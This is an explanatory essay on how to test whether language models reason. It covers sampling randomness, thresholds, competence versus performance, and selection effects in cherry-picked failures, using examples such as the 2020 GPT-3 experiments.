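# Testing the claim that language models can reason but not consistently

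## What the claim says and why every result seems to fit it

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of writing to continue a text. A user gets an answer by giving it a question to continue. By 2020 such models could answer some questions that seem to call for reasoning, such as sums written in words, small logic puzzles, and questions about what would happen if the laws of physics changed. They also got many such questions wrong, sometimes easier ones than they had just got right. People often describe this by saying that language models can reason, but not consistently.

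Alex Turner (2020) gave an early statement of that view in *To what extent is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in the summer of 2020, shortly after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. The post presents a series of conversations in which Turner used the text-adventure game AI Dungeon to have GPT-3 play the physicist Stephen Hawking. Turner asked about a bullet fired straight up, without air resistance, in a world where gravity switches off after three seconds. The model correctly answered that the bullet would never come back, since three seconds of gravity hardly slow a bullet. With five minutes of gravity, the bullet has time to stop and fall. The model got this version wrong at first, but got it right when Turner asked again in more detail. It also said that the bullet would fall back if gravity lasted longer than about two minutes, which is roughly correct for a fast rifle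 bullet. When Turner then asked about three minutes, the model contradicted this by answering that the bullet would fly off forever.

One participant in the thread found it "pretty undeniable" that GPT-3 could reason to an extent, but added that it "can't seem to do it consistently", and compared it to a person who is sometimes clear-headed and sometimes confused. A sceptic in the same thread gave the inconsistency as a main reason for doubt, arguing that if GPT-3 had some reasoning process, its output wouldn't swing between good answers and gibberish. Both had seen the same transcripts and thought the inconsistency was real, but they drew opposite conclusions from it.

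### How one prompt gets right and wrong answers

Some of the inconsistency comes from how the model produces text. The model takes the prompt and computes a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) in a fixed vocabulary, which for GPT-3 contains about 50,000 tokens. A separate procedure draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back to the model to get probabilities for the next token. GPT-3 could not delete a token once it was drawn, so an unlucky draw near the beginning could make the whole answer wrong.

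The temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. In effect, the procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives "eight" a probability of 60% as the next word, "four" 30% and "six" 10%. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the procedure picks the most likely token nearly every time, so the same prompt keeps producing the same answer, which may be wrong.

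A run is one answer from the model to one prompt. The success rate, p, is the probability that a run on a given problem, under stated conditions, is correct. If the right answer in the example is just the word "eight", p is 0.6 at a temperature of 1 and 0.78 at 0.5, although the model is the same. Turner's thread gives some rough success rates. Turner judged about 30% of the responses decent for a question about a man who pretends to read a French book. Another question was a sum about birthday cakes, with two a year for 25 years minus one that a thief took, so the correct answer was 49. The model first answered 586, and it never reached 49 in many further runs.

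Current models usually write out intermediate steps, called the working or the chain of thought, before they answer. The model also samples this text token by token, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different steps, and the model may identify an error in one run but not in the next.

Random sampling would make the answers vary even if the model had a good method for the problem, so variation alone is poor evidence for the sceptic's view that it has none. Sampling doesn't show that the optimist is right either, because the correct answers could still have come from a method, from memory or from luck.

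### Which results would count against the claim

Take the claim as people usually word it, and suppose that a tester gives a model ten problems.

The claim is compatible with every possible result when a model answers ten problems. If all ten answers are right, that looks like capability, and anyone who holds the claim can add that the inconsistency will turn up on harder problems, or on the same problems tomorrow. If all ten are wrong, that looks like inconsistency, and the capability may yet appear under a better prompt. If some are right and some are wrong, the claim seems plainly true.

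Something close to this happened in the 2020 thread. One participant gave GPT-3 the opening of a small logic lesson about made-up words, liked the first continuation, and then ran the prompt several more times and got nonsense. The participant took the good run as proof that GPT-3 was perfectly capable of sophisticated logic, and explained the bad runs by saying it thought it was supposed to act like a dumb human.

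The mixed outcome is also much weaker evidence than it looks, because rival explanations predict it too. A program that answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin does no reasoning, but it will still get some right and some wrong 99.8% of the time.

Sceptical verdicts can be just as hard to contradict. The position paper *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) concluded that GPT-4, which it rated the best language model of its day, was "utterly incapable of reasoning", despite its "sporadic displays of ingenuity". Without a rule, fixed beforehand, for telling a merely ingenious answer from a reasoned one, every new success can be dismissed as another sporadic display. A participant in the 2020 thread admitted thinking, whenever GPT-3 did something impressive, that it could have done so by matching patterns. The same participant asked the doubters to name the simplest problem that would change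 their minds. The sceptic proposed a Turing test, in which competent judges question a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a machine, but this leaves the choice of problem to the judges.

### The blanks in the claim

No result can contradict the claim until someone specifies the model version, the family of problems, the conditions, the threshold, and what counts as reasoning.

The version matters because one name can cover several models. In 2020, the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published a set of prompts that GPT-3 had failed. The blogger Scott Alexander later tried six of them on an improved GPT-3. According to *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), the newer version gave four correct answers, one questionable answer and one wrong one. The claim that GPT-3 couldn't handle those six prompts was therefore true in 2020 but mostly false two years later. Turner's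 transcripts also include a few answers from GPT-2, GPT-3's weaker predecessor. In a note added in August 2020, Turner warned that GPT-2 had produced the first reply in the game's custom mode.

A problem family is a set of problems that the same method solves, such as three-step arithmetic word problems with numbers below 100. If the claim doesn't name a family, someone defending it can cite easy problems as evidence of capability and hard ones as evidence of inconsistency, without showing both in the same family.

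Conditions include the wording of the prompt, the temperature, any tools the model may use and how much working it may write out. In the 2020 thread, one participant had trouble getting GPT-3 to say how many cookies there are on four plates of two cookies each. Another laid the question out like a textbook exercise and posted the model's correct answer, eight. The first participant then needed about twenty tries to get an eight, and most of the other answers were four or a list of possibilities. Their settings may have differed, or one of them may have been lucky, but nobody recorded enough to tell.

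The claim has two halves, so testing it requires two thresholds. A tester might set them at success rates of 60% and 95% on the chosen family. A rate below 60% would refute "can reason", and a rate above 95% would refute "not consistently". These figures are arbitrary, but that does little harm if the tester writes them down before seeing any results. The right lower threshold depends on whether "can reason" means a single success, a rate well above guessing, or dependable performance.

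The last blank, what counts as reasoning, is the hardest to fill because a right answer doesn't show how the model reached it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question from a common-sense benchmark. Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". A model can pick the right option just by associating "people" with "populated", without any intermediate steps. To measure reasoning, a tester has to choose problems on which such associations fail, or say what evidence besides the answer will count.

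Some sceptics understand "reasoning" in a way that makes testing pointless. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that the standard definitions of reasoning don't fit the computations of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. That may be correct as an analysis of the word. But if it is, no score could show that a transformer reasons, and its mistakes on puzzles are not further evidence that it doesn't. Anyone who accepts the argument should say so before the test, because the result can't change their view.

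### Refutability

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a statement is scientific only if some possible observation could show it to be false. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) applies this standard to reports that language models derive new science and have human-level general intelligence, and concludes that the reports fail it.

Mossel's reasons are mostly practical. The public can't search the training data of the major commercial models, so when a company or a scientist announces that a model has found something new, outsiders can't check whether the finding was already in the data, perhaps in other words or another language. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its experiment. Reports generally leave out the full transcript, so readers can't tell how much of the idea came from the scientist's prompts. Mossel also complains that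 failed attempts tend to go unreported, and that nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved with the same resources and no AI. He proposes publishing the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself and the complete transcript. He names IBM's Granite models as a notable exception to the secrecy, since IBM has released the data, the training procedure and the models.

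These obstacles are real, but they differ from the problem with "can reason but not consistently". Suppose a scientist says that a model derived a lemma it had never seen. That statement is refutable in Popper's sense, because a copy of the lemma in the training data would refute it, but outsiders lack access to that data. The everyday claim would still fit every result even if companies published everything they have, because nobody has said which result would refute it.

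Sceptical claims have largely the same faults. A sceptic who says that the model merely retrieved its answer can't search the training data either, and can always suppose that the source is there in some other wording. A reported failure may vanish with the next update, as several of GPT-3's did. A failure reported without its transcript may be due as much to a confusing prompt as to the model. Mossel (2026) concedes the central point in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, a retitled June revision of his paper, where he writes that current reporting practice makes it impossible to tell whether a model reasoned or reproduced a source without credit. He still describes such reproduction as widespread in the theoretical disciplines. He can point to experiments that extracted training text from models word for word, which show that retrieval happens but not that it produced any particular proof.

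"Undecidable" also seems too strong. Mossel cites, as evidence of retrieval, a finding that models' scores collapse when researchers change the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. If a collapse is evidence of retrieval, then a score that holds up must be some evidence of reasoning, and a tester can observe either without seeing the training data. Mossel also suggests comparing a model's answers on older and newly derived knowledge, which would work in a similar way if the tester knows roughly when the training data ends. Without access to the training data, it is very hard to tell where a single answer came from, but much easier to learn how a model performs across many new problems.

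In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still called the science "far from settled". In November, two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean declared full confidence in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A mathematician had produced the proof with the AI model Claude. Even then, De Toffoli and Duede replied in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight and understanding, which moves the dispute from what the model produced to what "proof" means.

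## Deciding what "capable" and "reasoning" mean before testing

One participant in the 2020 thread thought that people disagreed about GPT-3 partly because they meant different things by "capable". The participant imagined a box that outputs gibberish half the time and well-formed, original arguments the other half, and that counts as capable of reasoning in some senses of the word but not others. The participant argued that GPT-3 was capable in the literal sense, because it had solved reasoning problems at least once, and in a probabilistic sense, because it favoured correct lines of reasoning over incorrect ones in many subjects. But the participant did not consider it capable in the practical sense, which matters when someone has to rely on the output.

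The existence, above-chance and reliability readings of "capable" can lead to different verdicts even after a tester has specified everything else. For example, a tester might give one dated version of a model a family of newly written arithmetic word problems, each with three steps, numbers below 100 and four answer choices. The model runs at a temperature of 1, without tools and with no limit on how much working it can write. The chance rate, the success rate of blind guessing, is 25%.

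### The existence reading

On the existence reading, "can reason but not consistently" means that the model gets at least one of these problems right in at least one run and gets at least one wrong.

The writer Gwern Branwen, who experimented with GPT-3 in June 2020, defended this reading by arguing that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A model can fail because the prompt is confusing, the examples are too few or the sampling settings are bad, but it is unlikely to answer a difficult question correctly without the relevant knowledge. Gwern compared this to giving an IQ test to a child who dislikes the tester, since the child can easily fail on purpose but is unlikely to get a top score by accident. In OpenAI's evaluation, GPT-3 scored below chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A better prompt later raised the score above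 70%, so the first result was not proof of inability.

Under this reading, no number of failures can refute the claim, because the next run may be right or somebody may find a better prompt. A program that guesses at random will also pass eventually. If each run succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which researchers call pass@k. It approaches 1 as k grows, for any p above zero. Ten random guesses at a four-option problem include a right one 94% of the time. The participant who needed about twenty tries to get the answer "eight" cookies from GPT-3 learned very little from the success, because a program that picks a whole number from 1 to 20 at random would pick eight at least once in twenty tries 64% of the time.

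A program that draws from 50,000 tokens at random would need about 10^47 runs, on average, to produce one particular ten-token answer. The existence reading is therefore strongest where a right answer is long and someone can check it. Nobody could have guessed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that passed Lean's checks in November 2026, and nobody could have copied it whole, since no earlier proof existed. One success is enough in that case, although a mathematician and a model achieved it together. The reading also suits people who worry about a single success, such as a bank that wants to know whether a model could ever break into its systems. For short answers, a success is evidence of capability only if the tester also reports the chance rate and the number of tries.

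### The above-chance reading

With the thresholds of 60% and 95% from the earlier example, the claim on this reading is that the model correctly answers at least 60% of new problems from the family, but fewer than 95%. A rate below 60% refutes the first half of the claim, and a rate of 95% or higher refutes the second.

The case for this reading is that guessing is unlikely to produce a high score over many problems. On 100 four-option problems, a blind guesser gets 25 right on average and reaches 40 less than once in a thousand attempts. The 2020 participant made a similar point about open-ended text, where a model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every step. It would be very difficult for a model to repeatedly favour correct arguments over incorrect ones, in many subjects, without something resembling reasoning.

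*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (June 2026) similarly defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. A single failed item doesn't count as a missing capability, because the model may have had an unlucky run, the wording may have been ambiguous, or the scoring program may have misread the answer. A single success requires the same caution.

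The above-chance reading can't distinguish reasoning from other ways of beating chance. A model that has memorised the answers or found a cue in the wording will also score far above 25%. The reading rules out only blind guessing, so a test that uses it also needs a definition of "reasoning".

### The reliability reading

Here "capable" means that the model answers at least 95% of new problems from the family correctly. A lower rate refutes the claim that it is capable. The 2020 participant's example was a driverless car that picks its steering and braking at random and sometimes crashes into a shop window or drives into the sea. Nobody would call that car capable of driving, however well it drives the rest of the time. This definition is the right one for a user who has to decide whether to check every answer.

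This reading is a poor fit for the claim that models can reason but not consistently, because the claim contradicts itself if "can reason" already means "reasons consistently". People who read "capable" this way usually deny that models can reason, and much of their dispute with the optimists is about what the word means. The reading also fails to separate the model from everything around it. The same participant pointed out that the car might have an excellent model of the road but a bad procedure for choosing among its options, in which case a better procedure would fix it.

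Of the three readings, only the above-chance one lets a test refute each half of the claim separately. The intuition behind Gwern's maxim is still worth addressing, because a model may well fail for reasons that have little to do with reasoning.

### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance. Competence is the underlying capacity, such as a speaker's knowledge of a grammar, and performance is the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the example of a child who misunderstands the wording of a question and so fails a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs.

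The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Machines sometimes fail in strange ways that people don't, and Firestone asked how to tell whether such a failure reflects a deep difference in capacity or is only superficial.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives the fullest treatment of performance and competence in language models. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Neither definition mentions knowledge, so nobody has to settle first whether a program can know things. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student may do badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf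 complain that researchers who study models nearly always look for the first kind of case and seldom for the second. They suspect that this habit comes from a reasonable wish not to treat programs as people.

They describe three kinds of interference. The first is a demand the test makes that is unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank used two methods to test whether models are sensitive to grammar. In the first, they showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which sentence was better. In the second, they asked nothing and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. The second method often produced better results, because a model can track grammar without being able to answer questions about it.

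Unequal conditions can create the same problem in comparisons with people. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the task. When Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

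A second kind of interference is a limit on how much computation the model can do before it answers. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times. Researchers gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks into jars to make small lamps and had to get larger jars because something was too big. With few repetitions, the model preferred "jars" as the thing that was too big. When the researchers increased only the number of repetitions, it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

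The third is interference inside the network. Nanda and colleagues trained a small model to add numbers that wrap round after a maximum, as hours do on a clock. The model developed a general method while it still held memorised answers from its training examples, and those answers kept harming its results on new sums until further training removed them.

### When interference excuses a failure

If the distinction between competence and performance is used carelessly, a claim of competence becomes as hard to refute as the existence reading, because a defender can blame any wrong answer on performance. That explanation becomes testable if the defender names the interfering factor and predicts that the model will succeed without it. If the model still fails once the factor is removed, the defender has to give up that explanation.

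The glow-stick example meets this condition well, because the researchers changed only the amount of computation, which adds no information about lamps or jars. The result for nested sentences is a little weaker, because a few worked examples may show the model how to solve the task as well as explain what the task is. Researchers could check this by giving examples that have the same answer format but need a different method. If the model also succeeds with those, the format was probably the obstacle.

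A dispute about analogies shows what happens when the condition is left open. Webb and colleagues reported that models match or beat the average person at puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and found that the models' scores fell. They took this as evidence against a general ability to draw analogies. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, and that models count badly unless they can run a program to do it. If they are right, a model that can run such a program should do about as well with the shuffled alphabet as with the normal one. If it still does much worse, counting was not the main problem.

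Testers can also go wrong by trying one aid after another until something works. A tester who tries fifty prompts and reports the best has gone back to the existence reading. They should pick the factor first, or at least confirm the improvement on fresh problems.

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, build conditions of this kind into the definition. Roughly, a model is capable of something if it would reliably succeed at it if it tried. This account combines the reliability reading with the idea of competence, since it requires reliable success but doesn't count failures when the model isn't trying.

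It is hard to say what "trying" means for a program that continues text. In the 2020 thread, a participant explained GPT-3's nonsense by saying that it thought it was supposed to act like a dumb human. This explanation has some merit, since a model continuing a story about a confused character may produce a wrong sum because it fits the story. On the conditional account, the explanation excuses a wrong sum only if the model reliably gets the sum right when the prompt plainly calls for a correct answer. A tester can apply this condition by fixing the prompt in advance and checking that the model at least addresses the question.

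### From inconsistency to "no reasoning"

The sceptic in the 2020 thread argued that a system with a real reasoning process wouldn't be so inconsistent. Konstantine Arkoudas made a stronger version of this argument in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*. He gave the model 21 problems, most of which he had made up so that it couldn't have seen them, and reported that it solved none. He expected the reply that people make mistakes too, and answered that a careless or tired person would promptly correct them. A person who made GPT-4's mistakes, and kept making them under repeated questioning, would in his view lack basic concepts such as logical entailment. If that person gave impeccable answers elsewhere, he would suspect memorisation or cheating.

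Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out the general form of this argument. If a model has a capability, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capability is enough. If it fails at some such task, we should become less confident that it has the capability, because the capability no longer best explains its successes. They accept that such arguments can be informative but make four objections.

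The first is that something else may explain the failure better. Their example is the difficulty models have had counting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters. One of Arkoudas's problems is open to the same objection. He asked GPT-4 to count 27 negation signs in a row, and it answered 28. On other attempts its answers were as far off as 50 and 54, even when he told it to take its time. Tokens that each cover several signs could explain this, and Arkoudas himself writes that this sort of counting isn't necessarily reasoning.

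Another of his problems produced a failure that is harder to excuse, because tokens don't explain it. Mable had a heart rate of 75 at 9 a.m. and normal blood pressure at 7 p.m., and she died at 11 p.m. GPT-4 said it was impossible to tell whether she was alive at noon. Its answer ended with advice to see a healthcare professional, so the medical setting may have triggered a trained habit of caution. A tester could check this by asking whether a light bulb that was working at 9 a.m. and 7 p.m. and burned out at 11 p.m. was working at noon. A correct answer would give that explanation some support, but without such a test, the failure counts against the model.

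The second objection is that people also fail in predictable ways, yet we still say they can reason. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say "two" without noticing that it was Noah. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a surgeon says "that boy is my son" and the expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. They kept giving this answer when users changed the story so that it no longer fitted. In both cases, a familiar question seems to prompt a familiar answer too quickly.

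This could explain how GPT-4 went wrong on one logic problem. Arkoudas asked it to find a case in which P implies Q, but P is true and Q is false of the same object. No such case exists, but the request assumes that one does, much as the question about the Ark assumes that Moses built it. It doesn't explain why GPT-4 produced a "proof" that such a case exists when Arkoudas then asked it to prove either that one does or that none does. Most people who have fallen for the Moses question see the mistake once someone points it out.

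The other two objections are about what critics need to define. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that critics who suspect a model has seen the test must say how new a problem has to be. Changing the names in an old puzzle may not make it new enough, but people also rely on problems they have met before. Critics must also say how finely they divide abilities. If "reasoning" covers arithmetic, counting, common sense and formal logic, it isn't clear which ability a given failure counts against.

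Even if all four objections fail, the argument shows only that we should be less confident that the model reasons. How much less depends on how often a model would fail under each rival explanation. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be a reasoner that makes occasional errors or a pattern-matcher, and that a pattern-matcher would fail a given problem 60% of the time. If a reasoner would fail it 10% of the time, one failure lowers the probability that the model reasons from 50% to 14%. If a reasoner would fail it 40% of the time, the probability falls only to 40%. The 2020 sceptic's argument depends on the assumption that reasoners rarely err, and the sceptic gives no evidence for it.

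GPT-4 failed all 21 of Arkoudas's problems. Such consistent failure is better evidence of inability than mixed results would be, and it supports the conclusion that GPT-4 in 2023 could not do problems like those. It doesn't support the broader claim that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable of reasoning", which covers every family of problems.

### What "reasoning" has to exclude

Arkoudas defines reasoning as making arguments and, above all, justifying them. He concludes that nobody can assess a system's reasoning without asking it to explain its output. The definition is sensible, but it makes the test depend on the model's written explanations, and researchers dispute whether these show how the model got its answer.

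Defining reasoning by what it must exclude is more practical. A model reasons about a family of problems if it gets its right answers by a method that also works on new problems in the family, and not by guessing, recall or a shortcut. The method need not be a human one. In Millière and Rathkopf's example, a model that had learned a general procedure for addition would be competent even if no person adds that way, but one that had memorised a giant table of sums would not be, because the table is no use for a sum that isn't in it.

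Sceptics' most common alternative to reasoning is recall. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) takes seriously the idea that a model is a look-up table that pairs inputs with stored outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, so the obvious test is to use inputs that the model can't have stored. Yetman describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small model on move sequences from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules. They removed a quarter of the possible games from the training data and then tested the model on games of all kinds. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which a table of stored games could hardly have done.

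This test doesn't rule out a looser kind of recall, in which the model might retrieve the answer to the most similar input it has seen. A translation program that has stored "kitten" but not "kitty" could match the two by the pairs of letters they share and give the French for "kitten", which would be right. Yetman replies that sorting inputs by their features already requires the system to represent those features. That seems correct, but he is asking whether models have internal representations, which is a weaker requirement than reasoning. Approximate retrieval could therefore still explain correct answers on a reasoning test. It works when similar problems have similar answers and fails when a small change in the problem changes the answer.

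A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, as when a model picks "populated areas" because the question mentions people. Shortcuts can be hard to separate from methods because a model may use both. Van Duijn and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4 had to decode sentences written in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded sentence was likely English and 13% of the time when it was unlikely. The gap shows that GPT-4 relied on what sounded plausible. But plausibility can't lead a model to an implausible sentence, so the 13% suggests that GPT-4 could also apply the code to some extent, and it would be a mistake to class the result as only reasoning or only a shortcut.

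The remaining possibility is that the model reasons but sometimes slips, making an occasional error in a method it otherwise applies correctly, such as failing to carry a one. This is presumably what many people mean when they say that a model can reason but not consistently. To test it, they have to say how the results would differ if one of the other possibilities were true instead.

| Explanation of the right answers | Repeated runs on one problem | Variants that need the same method | Longer problems of the same kind |
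|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Right at about the chance rate, with errors spread over the other options | Still about the chance rate | No change if the number of options stays the same |
| Recall of a seen solution | Nearly always right on a problem it has seen | Sharp fall, often because the model gives the answer to the original | Sudden failure once the problem is longer than any it has seen |
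| Shortcut | Mostly the same answer each time, right or wrong | Right where the shortcut still fits, and possibly below chance where it points to a wrong answer | Little change while the misleading or helpful cue remains, with no regular effect of length |
| Reasoning with slips | Mostly right, with errors that vary from run to run | About the same success rate as before | Gradual fall, because each extra step is another chance to slip |

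No column is enough by itself. A model that always gives the same right answer may have a dependable method or a good memory, and only variants can distinguish the two. Reasoning with slips predicts a success rate that stays about the same across variants, but so does guessing, so the tester also needs to know that the rate is well above chance. The predictions are also only tendencies. At a temperature near zero, for example, slips will repeat because nearly everything does. A model may also recall some problems and work out others, and its average will then fit none of the rows, which is a reason to record results for each problem separately.

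The table also shows why inconsistency should not be used as evidence without specifying its type. Errors that vary between runs of the same prompt look like slips. If they vary instead with irrelevant changes in wording, they suggest recall or a shortcut, which is much stronger evidence against the claim that the model reasons.

### Whether people would pass

The exclusions assume that matching patterns and reasoning are different things. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) question that assumption in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* by giving people and models the same problems. They wrote 433 short everyday problems, each with two possible answers. In one, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In another, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader must say where the painting is now. They gave the problems to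 46 language models and, in January 2025, to 142 people, who each answered 55.

People got 71% right, where guessing would give 50%. The best models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got 90% and 87%. If the threshold is 60% for being able to reason and 95% for reasoning consistently, then people and both models can reason about these problems, but not consistently.

People's errors depended on details that should make no difference. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% correctly said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. People were also somewhat more accurate about the direction of a distant city than of a nearby painting, though turning around moves neither. Many models made similar errors on the same problems. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best predicted the human ones, got only 61% right.

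The errors also didn't look like slips. Studdiford and Lupyan had a second group of 70 people answer some of the questions twice. People tended to repeat their mistakes, and some wrote justifications for them. In the paper's statistical model, a wrong first answer made a wrong second answer several times more likely. That figure is hard to interpret because the paper describes repeating only the questions that people had missed, which seems to leave no correct first answers for comparison. Still, by the table's standard, people's results on these problems look more like a shortcut than like reasoning with slips.

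Some of the errors may be more reasonable than they appear. A reader told that there is stew and that somebody has turned on the stove may assume the stew is about to go on it, because there would otherwise be little reason to mention the stove. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, and they asked only for the more likely answer. A result of under 1% suggests that nearly everyone understood the stew question differently than Studdiford and Lupyan intended. The direction problems are less ambiguous, and content had a much smaller effect on the answers to them.

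The researchers then identified attention heads, the components of a model that pass information between words, and sorted them by what they responded to. Some responded mainly to content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, and others to structure, such as whether it was north or south of Ali. Switching off the content heads made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the structure heads affected the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because both match patterns.

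This is fairly direct evidence about the models, but for people it is an inference from similar errors, and two systems can make the same errors for different reasons. The researchers also found heads that track structure, and they don't deny that models or people can reason abstractly. A person who has just misplaced the painting can stop, think again and see the mistake. The most accurate models resembled people least, and the researchers couldn't look inside the proprietary ones to find out why.

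Matching and reasoning therefore don't exclude each other. Recognising that a new problem has the same structure as an old one, and so needs the same method, is a kind of matching and a large part of reasoning well. A test has to exclude lucky matching, where the model matches on something irrelevant, such as the word "stew", and gets the right answer only when that happens to fit. The variants in the table separate lucky matching from structural matching without requiring anyone to decide whether all thought is pattern matching.

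People would meet this standard for some families of problems and fail it for others. Arkoudas would accept that, since he denies that "humans can reason" is true without qualification and compares untrained reasoning to singing in the shower. Others judge models against an inflated picture of human competence, a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. A tester who wants to say that a model doesn't reason "as people do" should give some people the same problems, with the same instructions and variants.

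## What a failure found by searching shows

People who doubt that a model can reason often look for a question it gets wrong and publish the answer. The failure is usually real, but readers can't judge what it shows about the model's success rate unless they know how many questions the person tried. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by choosing examples based on how they turned out.

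### One failure in a hundred tries

Suppose one model fails 2% of the problems in a family and another fails 20%. A critic tries 100 random problems on one of the models and publishes a failure if they find one. The better model gets all 100 right with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the critic finds at least one failure about 87% of the time. With the worse model, the critic is practically certain to find one.

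The published failure had a probability of nearly 100% if the critic used the worse model and 87% if the critic used the better one, so it favours the worse model by only about 1.15 to 1. A reader who doesn't know which model the critic used, and who initially thought the two equally likely, should now give the worse one a probability of 54%. If the critic had tried a single random problem, the probability of failure would have been 20% for the worse model and 2% for the better one. A failure would then have favoured the worse model by 10 to 1, and the reader should have raised that probability from 50% to 91%.

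| Problems tried | Chance of at least one failure, better model | Chance of at least one failure, worse model | How far one published failure favours the worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 10 to 1 |
| 10 | 18% | 89% | 4.9 to 1 |
| 50 | 64% | over 99.9% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100 | 87% | over 99.9% | 1.15 to 1 |
| 500 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1 to 1 |

The published failure can look the same in every row, so it means little without the number of attempts.

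A critic who stops at the first failure can help readers more by reporting how many tries it took. The better model is a little more likely to get each problem right (98% against 80%), so each right answer before the failure is evidence for the better model. A first failure on the 12th try favours neither model by much, and from the 13th try onwards it favours the better one. A first failure on the 100th try favours the better model by more than 50 million to one, because the worse model would almost never get 99 problems right in a row.

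Critics don't usually choose problems at random. Someone who knows which problems are hard for models will find a failure sooner, so the number of tries indicates only how often models fail on the problems that person tends to set, which may be much harder than the rest of the problem family.

### The GPT-3 tests of 2020

The prompts that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published in 2020 are a good historical example because the two disclosed almost everything about their search. That August, Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in MIT Technology Review that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about, and gave some of its failures as examples. OpenAI hadn't given them access to the model, so Douglas Summers-Stay, an acquaintance who had access, ran their prompts.

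Most of the prompts were the beginnings of short stories, which GPT-3 had to continue sensibly. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead."

Marcus and Davis give the full list of 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They graded the results as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged other researchers from using the list to measure progress.

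They had good reasons, since they had designed the prompts to be difficult and had first tried them in AI Dungeon, the game that Turner used, which ran on some version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game handled well, without recording them, which left about 80 distinct prompts. The published list would look the same whether they had started with 100 prompts or 800, but GPT-3 would be a much better model in the second case. The list also contains near-duplicates. The cranberry prompt accounts for four of the 70 failures, because the first version accidentally left out the word "juice" and they ran it again.

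The filter also makes the list a rough test of how well one failure predicts the next result. Every prompt that stayed on the list had presumably failed in AI Dungeon, yet 45% of the runs on GPT-3 itself succeeded. These runs weren't exact repetitions, because the game had its own settings, but the first failure still predicted the second result poorly.

The published tests support this. Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt once at a temperature of 0 and once at 0.7, with some other adjustments to the sampling. In the list that Marcus and Davis published, GPT-3 succeeded in 48 of 82 runs at the lower temperature (59%) and 23 of 75 at the higher one (31%). For 67 of the failed runs, the list also includes a run of the same prompt at the other setting, and 22 of those other runs succeeded. A reader who saw only the failures wouldn't have known that GPT-3 could often continue the same story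 sensibly.

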